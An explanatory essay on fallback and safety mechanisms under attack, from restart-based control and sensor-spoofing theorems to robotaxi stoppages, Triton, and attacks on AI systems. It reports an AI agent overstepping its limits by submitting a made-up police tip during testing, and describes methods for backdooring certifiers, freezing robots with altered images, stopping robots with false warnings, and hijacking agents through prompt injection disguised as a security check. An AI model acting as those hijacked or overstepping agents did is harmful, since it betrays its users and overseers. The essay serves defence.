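*Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to prevent damage when an attacker takes over the computer. Heavy machinery and room temperatures change slowly, so even an attacker in full control needs time to do damage. The defence is to restart the computer from a clean copy of its software before that time is up.

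The computer repeats this sequence:

1. It restarts from read-only memory, with its network and other outside connections switched off.
2. The fallback runs and steadies the machine.
3. Meanwhile, another program works out how long the computer could safely run with an attacker in full control. The machine must stay safe until the next restart is complete, and the fallback must then be able to bring it back into the recoverable set.
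4. If there isn't enough time, the fallback stays in control and moves the machine further from danger.
5. If there is, the computer sets a separate hardware timer, turns its connections back on and starts the main controller.
6. The timer forces a restart. The computer can set it only once per cycle, so an attacker who arrives later can't postpone it.

Abdi and colleagues tried this on a laboratory helicopter with two motors and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 °C and 30 °C.

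| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time between restarts | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds |
| Time to reboot | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds (assumed) |
| Share of time the main controller was available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

In the harshest test, the attacker took over the helicopter as soon as its connections were on and turned off the fans. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but it made no progress because it spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering. In the warehouse, the attacker turned on both heaters while it was 45 °C outside. The computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C, and the fallback cooled the room down.

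The method suits slow systems much better than fast ones. Restarting also doesn't repair the weakness that let the attacker in, so the same attack may work again in every cycle. It prevents only physical damage, so an attacker could still steal data between restarts.

| | Fallback-safe MPC | Restart-based protection |
|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | The network's estimate of the state | Any software on the computer |
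| What must stay trustworthy | The simpler sensors, the monitor and the software | The sensors, the stored software and the timer |
| What starts the fallback | An alarm | A timer |
| Main cost | Unnecessary stops after false alarms | Time lost to restarts |

Restart-based protection has the big advantage that it doesn't have to detect an attack. The fallback takes over on schedule whether or not anything looks wrong. But both methods rely on sensors that work correctly. Abdi and colleagues allow for an attacker who falsifies readings inside the computer, which a restart fixes, but they say their guarantee does not hold if someone jams the sensors themselves.

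### When the monitor's own sensors are false

A recent theorem gives the conditions under which a monitor can cope with false readings. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies a learned controller that balances the load between the cells of a mobile network. Its monitor relies partly on reports from phones, and an attacker can easily buy phones.

The theorem covers a monitor that leaves the main controller in charge until the system has left a specified region, so it may not switch merely because it cannot determine whether the system has left. The attacker controls the main controller and q of the channels that carry the monitor's readings. If the readings have no noise and the switch is immediate, the monitor can guarantee safety if and only if it could still determine the safety-relevant quantity after losing any 2q channels.

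In the earlier car example, if an attacker controls one sensor (q = 1), the monitor has to switch at 26.25 metres, and the real gap is 20 metres.

- With two gap sensors, the honest one reads 20 and the attacker sets the other to 60. The monitor would get exactly the same readings if the real gap were 60 and the attacker had set the first sensor to 20. It must not interrupt in that case, so it can't interrupt in this one either, and the car crashes.
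- With three gap sensors, the readings are 20, 20 and 60. At most one is false, so the gap must be 20, and the monitor switches.

When an attacker can falsify one sensor (q = 1), three sensors meet the condition because removing any two leaves one that measures the gap, but two sensors are too few because none would be left. The condition removes 2q sensors rather than q because, when the attacker falsifies q of them, the monitor can't rule out that q honest ones are the false ones. If all the sensors measure the same thing, the condition requires at least 2q + 1 of them.

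Counting sensors is not enough when they measure different things. If a car with one gap sensor and two speedometers loses the gap sensor and one speedometer, the remaining speedometer can't show how far away the obstacle is. If an attacker adds a constant 40 metres to the gap reading, the false reading will not contradict either speedometer.

The general condition covers such cases. In this setting, the state x changes from one step to the next according to a matrix A, the readings are Cx, and Hx is the quantity that matters for safety. Two states that differ by z give the same readings on a channel if that channel's entry in CAᵏz is zero at every step k. The condition is that, whichever 2q channels are removed, Hz = 0 for every z that is undetectable on all the remaining channels, so states that those channels can't distinguish have the same value of Hx.

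The monitor doesn't need to recover the whole state, so it can sometimes tolerate more corrupted channels. In a simulated ring of six cells, it could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to protect every cell, two if only one cell mattered, and three if only the total load mattered. But if it had to protect three of the cells together, it could still tolerate only one.

### Why error rates do not help

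Engineers often describe a monitor by how often it misses a danger, but a rate measured on ordinary data poorly predicts how often the monitor will miss one under attack. If a monitor relies on two gap sensors, an attacker can make them read 20 and 60 every time, whether the real gap is 20 or 60. Better sensors or more computing power would not help, because the monitor receives identical data in both cases.

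Al-Eryani built such an attack for the six-cell network by corrupting two channels, one more than the monitor could tolerate. The monitor chose one of the states that fitted its data, and the attacker could determine which. The real load passed the overload threshold of 1 at step 16 and later reached 52.9, but the monitor's estimate fell below 0.1 and the monitor never switched to the backup controller.

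The attacker needs an accurate model of the network. The attack left detectable traces in 92% of trials when the attacker's model was wrong by 1%, and in 76% when it was wrong by 0.5%. This gives some protection, but a designer can't rely on it because a patient attacker can improve the model.

Small errors in the designer's model can make a network seem more tolerant of attack than it is. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data, an error of about 0.14% raised the number of corrupted channels the network could tolerate, according to the standard test, from one to three. The test counted differences that were visible in theory but far too faint to detect in practice. A designer should therefore check how clearly a difference shows up, as well as whether it exists.

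### What trusted sensors buy

The attacker usually can't reach every sensor. For example, someone with a bag of phones can falsify what the phones report but can't change a counter inside the base station. If the monitor can work out the safety-relevant quantity from the trusted sensors alone, it can ignore the others, and it doesn't matter how many of those the attacker controls.

Adding one trusted counter can sharply increase the number of corrupted channels a network tolerates. The six-cell network could tolerate one corrupted phone channel with two trusted counters, and all six with three. The counters' positions also mattered, as two in neighbouring cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring. Al-Eryani warns that another network could give the opposite result, but a designer can work out which placement is better before building anything.

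Even a sophisticated monitor is unreliable if it has no trusted sensors. One proposal for supervising several AI agents gives each agent a trust score based on how well its reports match what the others expect. Al-Eryani implemented a monitor of this type and fed the agents false readings that agreed with each other. Each agent accurately reported what it had received, so no trust score fell below 0.48, even as the network's load reached 35 times the limit. The same monitor easily caught an agent that was simply wrong, whose score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02.

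Trusted sensors don't help if the attacker changes the real situation instead of the readings. An attacker can use real phones to create traffic, and the monitor will measure it correctly and switch to the fallback on time. But the fallback also has to be strong enough to undo whatever the attacker can do. In a more detailed simulation, it coped with 2 extra sessions per period but not with 5, because it could not shed load fast enough.

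### Acting on every possible state

The theorem applies to monitors that are not allowed to interrupt until the system has left the specified region. A monitor without that restriction can keep the system safe with fewer sensors. It computes every state that fits its data and switches to the backup controller if any of those states is outside the region. The true state is always one of them, so the monitor always switches if the system has left the region.

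A car with such a monitor would brake if its sensors gave gap readings of 20 and 60 metres, because the gap might be 20. It would keep going if the readings were 40 and 60, because both are above 26.25. A stricter monitor that brakes whenever its sensors disagree would stop the car in both cases.

Al-Eryani compared five monitors under the same attack:

| What the monitor does | Highest load (limit 1) | Step at which it switches |
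|---|---|---|
| Trusts one possible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | Never |
| Finds the best fit to all the readings | 0.770 | 14 |
| Switches as soon as the possible states disagree | 0.228 | 5 |
| Switches when any possible state is outside the region | 0.580 | 13 |
| Does the same, but with an out-of-date estimate | 18.5 | 18 |

The monitor in the fourth row kept the network safe and left the main controller running eight steps longer than the strict monitor did. The best-fit monitor also kept the network safe in this attack, but it has no safety guarantee. The monitor in the last row switched to the backup two steps after the overload because it calculated the possible states at the start of its window of readings and did not carry them forward to the present.

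The monitor that accounts for every state gains safety but reduces availability, because it will sometimes stop a system that was in no danger. An attacker can exploit this to force a switch to the backup controller.

Noise makes unnecessary switches more likely. If the total noise over the monitor's window is at most v, the possible states can differ in the safety-relevant quantity by up to

D = 2v/γ

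where γ measures how clearly a difference in that quantity shows up after the worst choice of 2q channels is gone. In one example, γ was 0.913, the main controller was supposed to run at loads up to 0.20, and the monitor switched at 0.30. With noise of 0.03, D is 0.066, which fits into the margin of 0.10. With noise of 0.1, D is 0.219, and the monitor may switch when the load is normal. The system remains safe in both cases, but in the second it can't rely on its main controller.

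The same idea works for a controller that corrects commands instead of switching. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) built one for a drone that had to stay inside a fenced area. The drone had two position readings and two speed readings for each horizontal direction. If up to s sensors may be false, the filter tries every way of leaving out s of them and uses the rest to work out where the drone could be. It then picks, from the commands that are safe for all of those positions, the one closest to the intended command. In flight tests under a sensor attack, the drone behaved unsafely without the filter and stayed safe with it.

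With eight sensors, the filter has to check 8 cases if one sensor may be giving false readings and 28 if two may be. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) uses less computation to find a command that is safe for every possible state. It builds on *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024), which worked out exactly which states are possible.

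Sometimes no command is safe for all of them. Tan and colleagues' proof assumes that this never happens, which they say is hard to verify in general. In their experiments, the drone stopped and hovered if no safe command existed. That is sensible for a drone inside a fence, but an aeroplane can't hover and would need a different fallback.

### Tasks without a model or a safe region

All of these methods need a model that predicts what the system will do next and an explicitly defined safe region. Cars, drones and warehouses have both, at least approximately. Al-Eryani's theorem also assumes that the model is linear and that the attacker always corrupts the same channels. Al-Eryani says that an attacker who switches between channels can defeat some designs that withstand an attack on fixed channels.

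Many AI systems have no equation for the effects of their outputs, such as how a reader will use a chatbot's answer, and no measurable threshold, such as a stopping distance, for when a monitor should step in. Designers can still add a fallback, but they can't prove by induction that it will keep the system safe.

*Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes a fallback of this kind at Trustly, a payments company that uses machine learning to score payments for fraud. If a bank's data is missing, the system uses a model trained without that data. If all of those models are down, it uses a small one built into the main application. The fallbacks keep the service running but are worse at finding fraud. On a standard measure of how well a model finds rare cases without too many false alarms, performance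 fell by up to about 9% with the ordinary fallbacks and 58% with the built-in one.

In Simplex, the fallback is the part that engineers trust most, whereas Trustly's fallback is a weaker version of its main model and can also approve fraudulent payments. Refusing every payment would prevent fraud but shut down the business. The built-in fallback model handles less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume, so its weakness does little harm unless an attacker makes the other models fail.

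## When the safe state is unsafe or is what the attacker wants

No fallback state is safe everywhere. A car that stops on an empty road harms nobody, but one that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop from 30 mph but about 130 metres from 70 mph, and may not see a stationary car that far ahead. Stopping on a level crossing is about the worst thing a car can do, because a train can't swerve and takes much longer to stop. The car has to keep going until it is clear of the tracks, even if its camera has just failed.

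Fail-safe and fail-secure doors present a similar conflict. A building can connect its locks to the fire alarm so that they open in a fire, but then a thief can set off the alarm to get in. An emergency exit that opens only from the inside works better because it doesn't depend on detecting a fire, but it will still let out a thief who hid inside until closing time.

Even without an attacker, a fallback can put a system in a state that is dangerous in the circumstances, and an attacker can also trigger the fallback on purpose.

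### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, operated the car. Nobody had attacked it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The times below count from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

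| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing against the signal. The robotaxi is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating. |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane and stops in the next one, because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking now would avoid her, but the car speeds up slightly. |
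| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi had no one on board and was already pulling over when its remote operators connected, within five seconds of the impact.

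Stopping was the right response, and the car would have done no further harm by staying where it was, but it started moving again after a twentieth of a second. The software had mistaken the collision for one in which another vehicle clipped the car's side. Getting out of traffic is sensible after that kind of collision, and the pull-over routine did what its designers intended for it. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move.

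The car's left-hand camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the perception software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A crude check for wheel slip limited the harm better than that software did. It ended the manoeuvre when a wheel slipped, although the software never connected the slip with a person. Without the check, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

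The self-driving industry calls the state the car was heading for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that this name overstates how safe the condition is. The term means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest level available, and the engineering document that defines it excludes safety from its scope. Koopman argues that after a collision, a car shouldn't move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath it. Koopman also argues that a short wait for remote staff would have been justified.

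Koopman also suggests that the designers may have wanted stranded cars out of the way as fast as possible, because Cruise cars had blocked San Francisco streets several times and drawn bad publicity. If so, pressure to keep traffic moving made the fallback more dangerous.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars that November. It said a car with the new version would have stayed still in the October accident, according to *Investigation* (2025), the closing document from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. California had suspended the company's permits before the recall, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise later shut down its robotaxi business.

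Remaining stationary was the right fix for this accident, but a car that stays put after a collision will sometimes be in a fast lane or in front of a fire station. Other companies have since had problems when many of their cars stopped at once.

### Cars that stopped in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights there. Waymo had prepared its roughly 1,000 robotaxis in the city to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that their choice is safe. So many requests came at once that a backlog built up, and the cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

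Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day, after tow trucks spent hours removing cars. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency services after an earthquake or during a fire.

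Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports an online debate in which some people defended the cars, asking whether it was wrong to expect them to play safe when the infrastructure had failed, given how badly people drive in the same conditions. The argument is good for a single car at a single junction, where others can drive around it, but weaker for a fleet, because a hundred stopped cars may leave no way through. A comment from Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

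On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the road in Wuhan, China. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). A screen in one car displayed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The doors opened, but some passengers were too frightened of the traffic to get out. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local reports of people stuck for nearly two hours.

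The police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later, reports that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their minimal-risk routine, and that several drivers ran into the back of stationary cars. Baidu had not confirmed this. The company had still not published a cause when the service returned to some outlying districts in August, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

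If the explanation is right, the cars received the same command wherever they were when the connection dropped, and it was safe on a quiet street but dangerous on the ring road. A draft Chinese national standard, completed that June, requires a self-driving system to choose a reasonable response by itself when its connection is unstable or remote help fails. On a ring road, that might mean driving on to the next exit.

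A safe state also has to last. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that after the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, crowds and closed roads trapped about a dozen Waymo cars for so long that some of their batteries ran out. A car with a flat battery has to wait for a tow truck, so it can't move even when the road clears.

Stopped robotaxis are a small part of the safety record. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency responses, along with Waymo's own data showing far fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers have. But crash statistics may not count the harm a stationary car does to someone waiting for an ambulance. None of these stoppages needed an attacker, but someone who could cut the link between a fleet and its servers might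 get the same result as in Wuhan without touching a car.

### An attack that ended in a safe shutdown

In 2017, attackers got into the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, but the fallback worked. A safety instrumented system is a set of controllers, separate from the ones that run the process, that shuts the plant down if the pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. This plant's safety controllers were Triconex models from Schneider Electric, and they did not use machine learning.

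The attackers moved through the plant's networks to the safety system and installed malware, now known as Triton, that could reprogram the controllers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence research institute alleges that the attackers meant the safety system to operate unsafely while appearing normal. The plant would then have had no working fallback, and its operators would not have known until they needed it.

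The TRITON malware caused a fault, and the safety system carried out two emergency shutdowns. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically went into its safe state. The investigation that followed found the malware.

Part of the credit belongs to the design. The controllers had redundant processors that compared their application code. When the copies failed a validation check, the controllers shut the process down, investigators from the security company FireEye told Automation World (*Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*). *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) also attributes the shutdown to failed code validation. Because the designers had chosen to fail closed, the check didn't have to distinguish an attack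 from a broken chip. The plant also had a safe state that it could enter and hold. Shutting down a refinery is very expensive, but a refinery can stand idle, unlike an aircraft in flight.

The check found a mismatch partly through luck, because the malware had bugs. FireEye judged with moderate confidence that the attackers had shut the plant down by accident while still developing the ability to do physical damage. Andrew Kling of Schneider Electric also said, in Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*, that a mistake in the malware had tripped the controller and that a real attack had probably never taken place. If the attackers had written better code, the processors might have agreed, and the plant would have kept running without protection.

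The plant also wasn't using the controllers' physical key switch for protection. Dragos, a security company, found that the switch was in "program mode" during the attack. The FBI now advises plants to show operators an alarm whenever the key is in program mode, to audit the keys, and to keep safety systems on isolated networks.

Triton is therefore good evidence that a simple check with a safe default can turn an attacker's mistake into a harmless stop, but poor evidence that the check would stop an attacker who makes none. The backup controllers in the previous section have the same weakness, because their safety proofs hold only if the monitor and the fallback keep running as written. The Triton attackers also kept trying. They used the malware in June and again in August, and after the August shutdown they got into a file server to find out how the plant had responded.

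A shutdown can also be all that an attacker wants. In Dark Reading's *Industrial Safety Systems in the Bullseye*, the industrial-security specialist Ralph Langner pointed out that someone who only wants to stop a plant can "trigger a shutdown condition" and have the safety system stop it, without reprogramming that system.

### Forcing a model to abstain

An availability attack aims to stop a system from doing its work. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes an early example against machine learning. The attack targets image classifiers that answer only when a certifier can prove the answer stable, and otherwise pass the image to a fallback.

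For each class, the certifier computes the lowest and highest scores the class could get after any small change to the image. It certifies the answer only if the winning class's lowest score is above every other class's highest score. Suppose "stop sign" must score between 6 and 8, and no other class can score more than 5. The certifier then certifies "stop sign". If an attacker can widen the first range to, say, 4 to 8, the ranges overlap and the system abstains, even though "stop sign" may still have the top score and be correct.

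Lorenz and colleagues did this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and later triggers with a pattern in the input. Their attacker either supplies the finished model or adds examples to the victim's training data. Poisoning 1% of the data was enough to cut certified robustness, the share of images that get a proof, by up to 95 percentage points. Testing doesn't reveal the backdoor because the test images lack the pattern. The team also adapted existing backdoor defences, but these had little or no effect.

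The fallback then has to handle every input the system abstains on. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day and certifies 95% of them, leaving 500 for staff to check. If an attacker puts the pattern on half of the images and the system can't certify any of those, the staff have 5,250 to check. They can fall behind or spend about a tenth of the time on each image. If they rush, the system starts to make the mistakes that abstention was supposed to prevent.

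### Robots that heed false alarms

An attacker can stop a robot that heeds spoken warnings by making it hear a false one. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested this on a simulated home robot controlled by one of four models, from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the open-source group OpenGVLab. At each decision, the model received a picture of the room, a transcript of nearby speech, the conversation so far and a task, and it chose one of 25 actions. The attacker could only add a few words, phrased like an ordinary safety warning, to the transcript. This requires no knowledge of the model, and in a real building a hidden loudspeaker might be enough.

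The researchers tried seven sets of instructions for the model. One had the model trust whatever the microphone picked up, and the other six were meant to make it harder to fool. The table gives averages over the four models for the five most effective warnings. "Any disruption" includes stopping, calling a person for no reason, and pausing to acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task.

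| What the instructions told the model | Robot stopped | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust what the microphone picks up | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| Act only on registered voices | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6% | 49.7% |
| Become cautious, but don't stop completely | 24.2% | 53.0% |
| Reason through a four-step check | 22.0% | 42.3% |
| Treat all audio as unreliable | 11.7% | 40.9% |
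| Wait for several warnings within five seconds | 9.1% | 40.9% |

The instructions prevented many of the stops but much less of the disruption. In the most extreme case, Alibaba's model, when told to treat audio as unreliable, stopped in only 10% of trials but lost time in 98%, mostly by announcing that it had heard the warning and would ignore it. It also lost a lot of time without any attack, and the estimated increase due to the attack was 31.5 percentage points.

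An attacker can adapt to a defence that waits for several warnings, even though it looks like the best one in the table. Different warnings in succession generally stopped the robots more often than one warning repeated. The models seem to have treated the different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, as a safety engineer would treat two separate alarms, even though they all came from one attacker.

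Safety training doesn't seem to be the main cause. False warnings stopped a version of Alibaba's model with its safety training removed about as often as they stopped the original (14.5% of trials against 13.8%). The modified model was much more erratic when nobody was attacking it.

### Ignoring false alarms and heeding real ones

The strictest defence was to instruct the models to treat all audio as unreliable. With those instructions, each of the four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. The instructions may have done less harm than this suggests, because warnings that described a hazard, rather than ordering the robot to stop, had a weak effect throughout the study. Averaged over all the sets of instructions, a single descriptive warning stopped the robot in only about 2% to 11% of trials.

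The trade-off doesn't depend on that figure. Let s be the chance that the robot stops when it hears a particular warning. If a true warning and a false one produce the same transcript, and the model's other inputs are also the same, then s must be the same for both. An instruction that lowers s from 70% to 10% prevents most of the false stops but also most of the correct ones. Rewording the instruction can't separate the two cases, for the same reason that a monitor can't determine which of two contradictory gap sensors is wrong.

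A designer could try to choose s by comparing costs, as Chow's rule does for abstention. Suppose that ignoring a real warning costs 1,000, stopping for a false one costs 1, and a share π of all warnings is real. Stopping is better on average if

π × 1,000 > (1 − π) × 1

which holds whenever more than about one warning in 1,000 is real. Under ordinary conditions the robot should obviously stop every time. But the attacker can change π. Somebody who plays several thousand false warnings for every real one pushes it below the threshold, and the rule then recommends ignoring all of them.

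People can start ignoring a safeguard without calculating whether they should. Steinberg and Gal warn that staff who receive enough false alerts learn to disregard them, much as pilots might have switched off Auto GCAS after a false pull-up. An attack that at first only wastes time can thus leave a warehouse with robots that don't stop when someone is in their path. Availability attacks should therefore not be treated as a nuisance that a safe system can tolerate indefinitely.

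### Freezing a robot through its camera

An attacker can also stop a robot without raising an alarm. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked models that turn a camera image and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot movements. They changed each pixel of the image by at most 4/255 of its range so that the model's output meant "do nothing" or "finished". The attacker had full access to the model but did not know what the user would ask for, so the researchers looked for image changes that worked across many differently worded instructions.

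| Model | Success with random noise | Success with FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 95.4% |
| π₀ | 0.0% | 59.8% |

The average over the three models and four sets of simulated tasks was 76.2%. A real-world attacker would have to get into the camera feed or reproduce the changes physically, which the experiments did not test.

For an attacker, freezing a robot has two advantages over making it move wrongly. First, the attack lasts, because a frozen robot's camera keeps seeing the same scene. When a robot moves, the view usually changes and the altered image soon stops working. Second, a frozen robot looks like one that is on standby or has finished its job, so staff may not notice the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that a frozen robot could interrupt surgery or cause a collision.

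A backup controller like those in the previous section would probably not react either, because its monitor checks whether the next state is recoverable, and standing still usually is. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar machines and 61 of defences in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, and found that defences concentrate on checking actions and monitoring the robot as it runs. A filter that blocks dangerous actions cannot prevent harm caused by inaction. A robot whose inaction could hurt someone also needs a check on its progress, such as a timer that calls for help if a task stalls for a few seconds.

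### Using refusals against an attacking agent

Refusing is the safe state of a language model, and outsiders can trigger it. In July 2026 the security company Tracebit showed that defenders can use this, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. Companies already plant decoy passwords that raise an alarm when an intruder accesses them. Tracebit added a short text to its decoys that triggers an AI agent's own safety rules, so an agent breaking into the network refuses to continue after reading it.

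The researchers ran agents based on five leading models 152 times in a mock company cloud account with ten possible routes of attack. The agents completed at least one route in 91% of runs without the added text and 15% of runs with it. An agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained full control of the account in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it. The decoys triggered an alert every time.

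This is a good result for the defender, since an attacking agent that stops partway through is in a safe state for everyone but the attacker. But the text worked because the agent read it, regardless of the agent's purpose. An attacker could presumably plant similar text in the logs that a company's defending agent reads, and stop that agent during an attack. Tracebit did not test this, nor did it test models without safety training, which a serious attacker might choose. The method may therefore work best against attackers who use ordinary commercial models.

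### Making a fallback harder to exploit

Authentication can help if it happens outside the model. In the robot study, telling models to act only on registered voices reduced stops by less than ten percentage points, and it made Alibaba's model stop more often (94% of trials, up from 84%). This is unsurprising, because the model received a transcript, which doesn't show whose voice it was. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the voice before the words reach the model. Keeping the user's commands separate from background speech also seems to help. False warnings stopped the robots in 2.2% to 3.9% of trials when the user's commands arrived as text, compared with 4.9% to 14% when everything arrived as audio.

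A robot that obeys only registered voices will ignore a visitor who shouts "stop" after seeing a child behind it. One solution is to let anyone stop the robot with a button on its body, but require authentication for stop commands given from a distance. An attacker could then no longer stop a whole fleet with a loudspeaker or a hacked speech service, and would have to press the button on each robot in view of other people.

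Independent sensors give the system information that the transcript lacks. In the robot study, warnings that the camera could contradict had little effect, while a false warning about a fault inside the robot worked better because the model had no reading from that part. A temperature sensor in the motor would let the system check such a warning immediately. For dangers that a sensor can measure directly, such as heat, force or a hand in the way, engineers can connect the sensor to a hardware interlock that cuts the power without involving the language model. The attacker then has to falsify the sensor's reading, although, as with Al-Eryani's cautious monitor, one false reading may still force a stop.

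A robot or car can also slow down first and stop only if the danger is confirmed. The car in the earlier braking example needs 26.25 metres to stop from 15 m/s. At half the speed it needs

7.5 × 0.5 + 7.5²/(2 × 6) = 3.75 + 4.69 = 8.44 m

which is about a third of the distance. If the alarm is false, the car has lost a few seconds, and if it is real, the car has more time to find out and much less distance to cover. The slowing has to take place in the controller. As an instruction to the model, the graded response in the robot study replaced many of the stops with other delays. An attacker who repeats the alarm can also keep the car slow, and on a motorway that is a danger in itself.

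A fallback that relies on human operators needs enough of them for the busiest hour, not just for an average day. Ordinary faults are spread through the day, but a power cut or an attacker can make a whole fleet of driverless cars request help at once. Suppose 50 remote operators each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they handle 100 a minute. If 150 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes in the road.

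Companies could shorten the queue of requests by hiring more operators or by having cars ask for help less often. Waymo chose to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the number of confirmation requests, but Waymo introduced those requests as a precaution, so removing them also removes a check by a person. The draft Chinese standard also moves decisions from remote staff to the car. Whether this makes people safer depends on how often the car is wrong without help, and neither company has published those figures.

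Finally, an attacker gains less from each false alarm if the system recovers quickly. A robot forced to stop ten times a day loses five minutes if each stop lasts 30 seconds. If each stop lasts two hours, roughly how long some passengers reportedly waited in Wuhan, it loses 20 hours. But the system has to confirm that the danger has passed before it resumes, and that takes longer than the twentieth of a second the Cruise car waited.

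## Limiting what a hijacked language-model agent can do

An agent that manages its user's email also reads messages from strangers, some of whom will try to hijack it by prompt injection. David C warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Shortly before, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

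Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. A search program that kept rewriting its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. People in a red-teaming competition found 265 attacks that beat spotlighting and 178 that beat sandwiching. One message that got past sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before starting the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the attack looks like part of the request.

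David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged user tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model will always be confusable. If so, the designer's main decision is what the agent's tools allow, because a hijacked agent can do at most what the attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

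Researchers can test a design by assuming that the model is already compromised. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly. Some attacks failed even with no defence, because the call ran before the agent had loaded the data the attacker wanted.

### Limits outside the model

The simplest limits are set in ordinary program code between the model and its tools, so the wording of an email can't change them. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the inbox, but not to send or delete anything.

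The code should also deny every tool call that isn't on a list of permitted ones, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for files. A list of forbidden actions can omit a harmful one, as an incident from July 2026 shows. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, its instructions barred steps such as logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model submitted a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police. Nobody had attacked the model, and the police system marked the tip as spam, but a list of permitted actions would have prevented the submission unless the list included submitting forms.

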